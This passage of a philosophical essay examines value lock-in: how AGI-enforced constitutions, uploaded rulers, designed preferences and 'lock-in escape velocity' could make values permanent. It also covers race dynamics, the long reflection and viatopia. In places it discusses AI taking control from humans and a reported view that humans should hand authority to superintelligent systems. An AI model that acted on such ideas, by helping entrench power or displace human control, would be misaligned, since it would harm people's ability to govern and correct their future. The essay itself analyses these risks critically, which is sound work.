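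Designers can also make it easier to act on what such studies find. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) describes buildings made of modules that later owners can rearrange, and recommends keeping watch on technologies once people use them. People discovered that ride-hailing apps such as Uber had contributed to assaults on women only after the apps came into use, and companies then added emergency buttons and better checks on drivers. Adaptable design makes a technology easier to reverse, but it doesn't restore the earlier values of people who have got used to it.

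### Tests that express values

Brandt hoped to examine people's desires without relying on any values. His method was to remind people of the facts repeatedly, without using prestige, rewards or evaluative language. Nussbaum objects that keeping authority out already expresses a belief in independence and liberty. She shares those values but denies that the method is neutral. Brandt thought, for example, that an aversion to marrying someone of another race or religion was irrational because people got it from their culture and not from experience. But a child who learned only from experience might also lack a hatred of cruelty or a passion for justice, so someone has to decide which of a culture's lessons to keep.

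If history had gone differently, people might care more about loyalty to their ancestors than about independence. They could test a change in values by whether the elders approved of it and whether it was consistent with loyalty to the dead. The spread of contraception would fail these tests because young people decided for themselves, which is much of the reason we might think it was fair. These people might also regard open debate as a kind of manipulation, since it favours those who talk well. We could try to show that they acquired their tests through an unfair process, but we would need a test of fairness to show that, and they could make the same argument about ours.

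The tests can still be useful where people on different paths share them. Even people devoted to their ancestors wouldn't want anyone to forge the ancestors' words, so they would probably accept some version of the test of accurate information, though they would be less likely to accept that everyone must be able to refuse or go back. People on most paths might therefore agree that the dictator was wrong to put the drug in the water. Those who drank it might disagree, because they could judge a change in values by how calm it left everyone, and the drug left everyone very calm.

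## Lock-in: outcomes that fix the values of those who judge them

If the dictator's drug ran out, people might care about freedom again and could then condemn what he had done. If its effects were heritable, perhaps nobody would ever condemn it. Path dependence matters more when later generations can't revise the result, because a mistake then lasts much longer and the people it shapes don't see it as a mistake.

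Suppose a society has a cruel practice and a 10% chance of giving it up in each century. On average, the practice will last ten centuries. If something lowers that chance to 0.1%, it will last a thousand centuries on average. A good practice could last longer in the same way, so permanence isn't bad in itself. But people who make their values permanent need to have the right ones already, because they won't be able to correct them later.

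### What lock-in means

An influential definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. **Value lock-in** happens when powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before an event, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others.

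For example, suppose a society has a 40% chance of ending up with the values of path A, and a 30% chance each for those of paths B and C. An event that changed these chances to 96%, 2% and 2% would almost completely lock in the values of path A.

Lock-in in this sense differs from being hard to leave, since a dictator might be able to free his country at any time but never want to. A locked-in future can also keep changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times in the following centuries, but the long-run future could still depend on which country had won. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is therefore broader than some others. One that *What is lock-in* attributes to Stafforini and Vandermerwe requires some property of the world to be very likely to hold for a very long time.

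The definition has no sharp boundary, because people can disagree about how much uncertainty is "notable". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill treats lock-in as basically a large amount of predictable path dependence.

### Removing the limits on control

Rulers and reformers have often tried to make their values permanent. They failed partly because they died, couldn't control what their successors would value, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably pursue their goals without them. MacAskill argues that new technology could remove all three limits.

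Following *AGI and Lock-in*, MacAskill describes how a dominant power might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and make every military and police robot obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all, and reload the original from time to time to check whether the working versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

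All this depends on being able to give an AGI a chosen goal and later confirm that the goal hasn't changed, which nobody can yet do reliably. It also depends on the constitution being clear enough to apply to situations its founders never imagined. Even an AGI that preserved the founders' opinions perfectly might have to guess what they would have thought about new kinds of minds.

Very long lives would allow rulers to stay in power without successors. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued on Econlib (2005) that how long totalitarian regimes last depends mainly on succession. As long as free countries exist, he argued, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to outside influences,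 which can weaken their faith in the regime, or fall dangerously behind. He therefore feared any technology that solved the problem of succession, and any move towards world government.

People might also fix their own values. A religious zealot could choose to become unable to doubt, and a party loyalist could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Others might give in to neighbours who expected them to acquire an unshakeable horror of some unpopular opinion. Some of these changes would remove any wish to reverse them. A person who wanted to obey a certain teacher, and wanted to go on wanting this, would not want to undo either preference. Gandhi could use the same technology to fix his reluctance to murder before anyone offered him a pill that would weaken it, so the technology's effects depend on which values people have when they use it.

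### Removing disruption

A famine, an invention or a foreign army can bring down even a regime that controls its successors. MacAskill expects several of these disruptions to become rarer. Advanced AI could help rulers predict disasters and avoid mistakes. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power if people eventually discovered nearly everything there is to discover.

Concentrated power would remove competition. A world dictator might still give up power or think carefully about what to value, but would never have to face an opposing argument. MacAskill also thinks that people who seize such power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic. Even a benign world government would face no pressure from rivals to change.

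Rivals could also survive but be unable to conquer one another. Defence dominance means that holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it. MacAskill thinks defence dominance is more likely than not to hold between star systems, since an attacker would have to move resources across many light years while the defender watched them coming. Whoever settled the stars first might then keep them indefinitely. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond, so settlement could begin soon after an AI-driven burst of technological progress.

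Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *Liberalism Forever* that the first owners of a resource often lose their advantage through trade, invention or regulation. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, for example, once had an enormous lead in oil but doesn't dominate the world market today. MacAskill accepts that settlers might trade stars but thinks the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. He adds in a footnote to the collected series, *Better Futures* (2025), that secure borders alone would not lock in values, because ideas can cross them.

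### People made to approve

Designing successors is the lock-in mechanism that bears most directly on judging outcomes. MacAskill expects most new minds after AGI to be artificial, with preferences chosen by their makers. Parents might eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks the population of a future dictatorship would be much more likely to support the regime, because someone had designed them to, than to secretly hate it. A ruler who was certain that nobody would rebel would not need secret police. People usually imagine instead that most of the population would secretly hate the regime, as in *The Handmaid's Tale*.

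In the earlier example of approval as evidence, people's approval raised the probability that a change was good only from 50% to about 51%, and disapproval was more informative. If the people's makers guarantee that they will approve, nobody disapproves. Approval then leaves the probability at exactly 50%, no matter how many people approve or how sincere they are.

We may still learn something from the decision to design people this way. Rulers who expected people to like their world anyway would have less reason to guarantee it, so we might become more suspicious of a world if we learned that its rulers had done so. Designed people could also still be reliable about other things. If they reported that they worked sixteen hours a day and never saw their friends, we could believe them and judge their lives by our own values. They might be very happy, which most people would count in favour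 of their world. That might be all someone who values only happiness needs to know, but someone who also values freedom or truth would need to know more.

Rulers who wanted to know whether their world was good could leave some people's preferences unaltered and ask those people to judge it, much as doctors in a drug trial leave some patients untreated. Their approval would still have the usual weaknesses as evidence, because they would have grown up in that world, but they would at least be able to disapprove of it.

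Agreement on values can be designed without a dictator. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way. If so, loving parents could end it by giving their children the moral opinions that everyone around them considers decent. Suppose parents pass on an opinion to 90% of their children and nobody else adopts it. After twenty generations, the share of people who hold it falls to 12% of its original level. If parents pass it on to 99.99% of their children, the share is still 99.8% of its original level. Lewis was grateful that earlier educators had been so bad at shaping children, and in this example the rate of such failures determines how far the opinion declines.

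### Turning a short hold on power into a long one

A group can secure permanent power in stages. Suppose the leaders of a world government can almost certainly stay in office for ten years. In that time, they find a way to stay for another twenty, and during those twenty they find a way to stay for forty more. MacAskill calls this **lock-in escape velocity**, after the idea that people could live indefinitely if medicine extended their remaining lives faster than they aged. The decisive moment could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

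How long such a group lasts depends on how quickly its risks fall. In the table, the first term lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before. One column is for a 10% risk of losing power in every term, and the other is for a risk that starts at 10% and halves with each new term.

| Terms completed | Years in power | Chance of surviving with a 10% risk per term | Chance of surviving if the risk halves each term |
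|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10 million | 12% | 81% |
| Without end | | 0% | 81% |

With a constant risk per term, the group is certain to lose power eventually, even though its terms keep getting longer. If the risk halves each term, the group has about an 81% chance of never losing power. MacAskill gives the general condition. If *h*(*t*) is the risk per unit of time at time *t*, the chance of surviving until time *T* is e raised to the power of minus the total of *h* from 0 to *T*. A regime has a positive chance of lasting forever only if that total stays finite, so the risk must fall faster than 1/*t*. This condition is demanding, and no regime has lasted long enough to show that it could meet it. But the constant risk in the 10% column is alarming too, since it gives the group a one-in-three chance of ruling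 for ten thousand years.

The same process can work for ideas. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have started it with their constitution. Their liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years and grown more powerful. If the United States built AI-enforced institutions around those values, the founders would have affected the very distant future in roughly the way they wanted.

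### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that events this century will resolve about a third of our uncertainty, measured as variance, about how good the future will be. He estimates that most of this reduction will come from events other than human extinction or AI taking control from humans.

Suppose the future will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. If the variance of that value fell by a third by 2100, the chance of the good future would have moved from 50% to about 79% or 21%. That would be an extraordinary amount to settle in one century, but it would leave a great deal open.

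He presents the figure as his own view and doesn't calculate it from other estimates. He reasons that AGI will probably arrive this century, and that more likely than not it will cause very rapid technological and industrial growth. He thinks this growth will probably leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, and that some of the people in power will then probably entrench themselves, as rulers have done throughout history.

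He supported the first of these judgments with a 2025 forecast from the prediction website Metaculus, which gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. By late 2026, the AI company Anthropic had told investors that each new version of its model Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. This makes it more plausible that AGI will arrive this century and speed up technological growth. The later steps are less certain, because AGI could spread quickly among many countries and companies instead of putting one far ahead.

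### Whether effects wash out

MacAskill's essay responds to the objection that the effects of what we do now will fade over time. Its proponents point out that empires, religions and laws have all changed, and that hardly anyone in ancient Egypt could have predictably improved life today. They often treat extinction as the one exception, because it is irreversible.

He replies that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee it in the future. A ball on a roulette wheel moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles into a slot. If values have changed because people die, children disagree with their parents and foreign armies invade, then values might stop changing when those causes stop.

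He also argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who lived here. Anyone who thinks preventing extinction is worthwhile must believe that the likely replacements wouldn't be much better than humans. They therefore already have an opinion about how today's events affect the quality of the distant future.

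The roulette wheel shows only that values could settle, not that they will. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* later defended the idea in much more detail, but Goldstein and Salib point out that it assumes a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power. No such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are designed to prevent one, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for AGI to produce one if it is developed in liberal democracies. They also think that a group that shut itself off from unwelcome moral arguments would fall behind groups that didn't.

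This is a good reason to pay attention to institutions as well as technology. It is less reassuring about a power that has already defeated its rivals, which has no one left to fall behind. Escape velocity also means that a future dominant institution might look ordinary at first.

Goldstein and Salib also question whether value lock-in would matter much. They argue that markets serve people's preferences even when people are selfish, so a future with fixed and mediocre values could still satisfy nearly everyone. But someone who can design preferences can make people want whatever is cheapest to supply. A market would then satisfy those people perfectly, just as a prison would satisfy people designed to like imprisonment. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that lock-in is more worrying if welfare depends on things such as friendship or art, regardless of what people prefer.

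### The drift and lock-in dilemma

People who fear what later generations will value could try to stop values from drifting, most effectively with the tools just described, such as an AGI that enforces present values or children designed to share them. But they would then cause lock-in themselves and make their own mistakes permanent, as a Roman government would have made slavery permanent if it had succeeded in fixing its values.

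People with the tools to shape values could choose not to use them. Others might then use the same tools first, and those who cared least about leaving the future open would hesitate least. MacAskill notes that it can seem reckless not to lock in your values if the alternative is a society that fascists might one day take over. Fascists who feared a liberal takeover could use the same argument to justify locking in their own values.

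Even groups that would all prefer an open future can end up racing to lock in their own values. Suppose two groups each choose whether to hold back or attempt lock-in. These invented ratings show how good one group would consider each result.

| | The rival holds back | The rival tries |
|---|---:|---:|
| This group holds back | 8 | 0 |
| This group tries | 6 | 3 |

If both groups hold back, the future stays open and both rate it 8. A group that locks in its own values rates the result 6, because it knows it might be wrong, and the loser rates it 0. If both try to lock in their values, each has an even chance of winning, for an average of 3. With these numbers, a group does better by holding back only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will hold back too. If it is only 50% sure, holding back is worth 4 on average and trying is worth 4.5. Two groups that both want an open future might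 lose it because neither trusts the other to hold back.

Trust and ways of checking what a rival is doing would help these two groups. Neither would stop a group that preferred permanent rule to an open future, since that group would try to secure permanent rule regardless of what its rival did. AI executives and researchers already describe a similar problem. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), they increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own, and they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint.

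Locking in a single rule, that nobody may lock in anything else, would leave later people free to change almost every other value, but someone would have to enforce it. Anyone strong enough to stop every other group from taking permanent control is also strong enough to take it themselves. MacAskill also warns that a world that at first committed to only a few minimal moral norms might gradually lock in much more.

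In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should give up decisions to AI at all. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* described a view common among some employees of Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarised it as the belief that humans would and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The head of AI at Meta and the head of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute the view Axios described to him. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, and he distinguished AI running the world from AI driving a car. The distinction is sensible,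 but people could also come to be governed by AI without choosing it, by delegating one task after another until they could no longer take the decisions back.

### A long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity make itself safe and then wait before doing anything irreversible. During this **long reflection**, people would debate what is ultimately valuable. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested that the reflection might last tens of thousands of years and come before a decision such as whether to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). Other proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years.

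The proposal accounts for the possibility that present values are wrong, and waiting would sacrifice little compared with the size of the future. But Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacks it as spectacularly bad. In passages quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that large changes usually come from many small choices made at about the same time, and that within a few decades these changes can become too hard to reverse. Preventing that for centuries would require much more control than preventing nuclear war, and he thinks only a world government could do it.

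He also expects that people would get used to a static world of debate while they waited, and that many would come to consider it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the reflection might go on forever. People's approval would be weak evidence that it should, because the waiting would have shaped their views.

Some readers of Hanson's argument thought the reflection could allow most changes, including ones that would be very hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out changes that are irreversible even in principle. The reply was that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if people are willing to devote enough resources to reversing it. That seems right about roads and laws, but designed minds may be an exception, because if everyone in power wants to keep their current values, nobody is willing to devote any resources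 to changing them.

Another reader pointed out that humans lived for tens of thousands of years with little technological change, so a static society is at least possible. Timing is a harder problem, because the reflection is supposed to begin after people have dealt with dangers such as AI, and dealing with those dangers may require them to settle much of the future.

People might also be bad at reflecting on their values if nothing around them changed. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could undermine rationality and moral progress. Ventilators forced doctors to ask what death was, and cheap contraception led people to reconsider what sex was for. Philosophers could have raised either question without the technology, but far fewer people would have cared about the answer.

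Goldstein and Salib see a conflict between the reflection and economic growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 350 times larger in two centuries, so people could avoid radical change for that long only by preventing even modest growth. They ask how a reflection that allows growth would differ from the debate that liberal societies have been having for centuries. AI could speed up the reflection by doing millions of years of thinking in an hour. But if it reached conclusions that most people rejected, society would have to either impose them or let the AI argue for them like anyone else, in which case it might not persuade many people.

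An expiry date would answer part of Hanson's objection. If the restrictions ended after fifty years unless a majority voted to renew them, a small group could no longer keep them in place. An expiry date wouldn't help, though, if most people had come to love the restrictions and kept renewing them.

### Aiming for a waystation

MacAskill has since proposed a broader aim in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines **viatopia** as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. The long reflection would be one version of it. He compares society to people lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but know they would see more from higher ground.

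He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, although later generations have usually found such ideals appalling. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, but a rapid transition to advanced AI may create too many to handle without some idea of which matter most. A viatopia would have things that are useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win.

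Goldstein and Salib object to defining success by a threshold. MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power with a 20% chance of reaching that level, while democracy would certainly achieve 45% of the best future's value. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. MacAskill could avoid this problem by recommending whatever has the highest expected value, which his proposal allows.

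It is harder to say who decides whether a society is on track. People whose values developed along different paths might agree that a society should improve and still disagree about what counts as improvement. If "better arguments win" means only that later people think the better arguments won, it is as empty as Crane's wish for a school that grows in wisdom. MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, so its institutions would be partly locked in and would raise the same dilemma on a smaller scale. But a mistake in a rule protecting free debate is easier to live with, and perhaps easier to notice, than a mistake in everything people care about.

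Keeping options open also requires people who might want to use them. Goldstein and Salib defend democracy partly because voters don't have to know the best policy. They only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, but voters designed to be content would never notice. If AI systems could vote, whoever bought the most computing power might be able to create the most loyal voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest several constitutional limits, such as capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, or requiring anyone who creates new AIs to vary the AIs' political views at random. Random variation would mean that some of the voters judging a future had not been made to like it.
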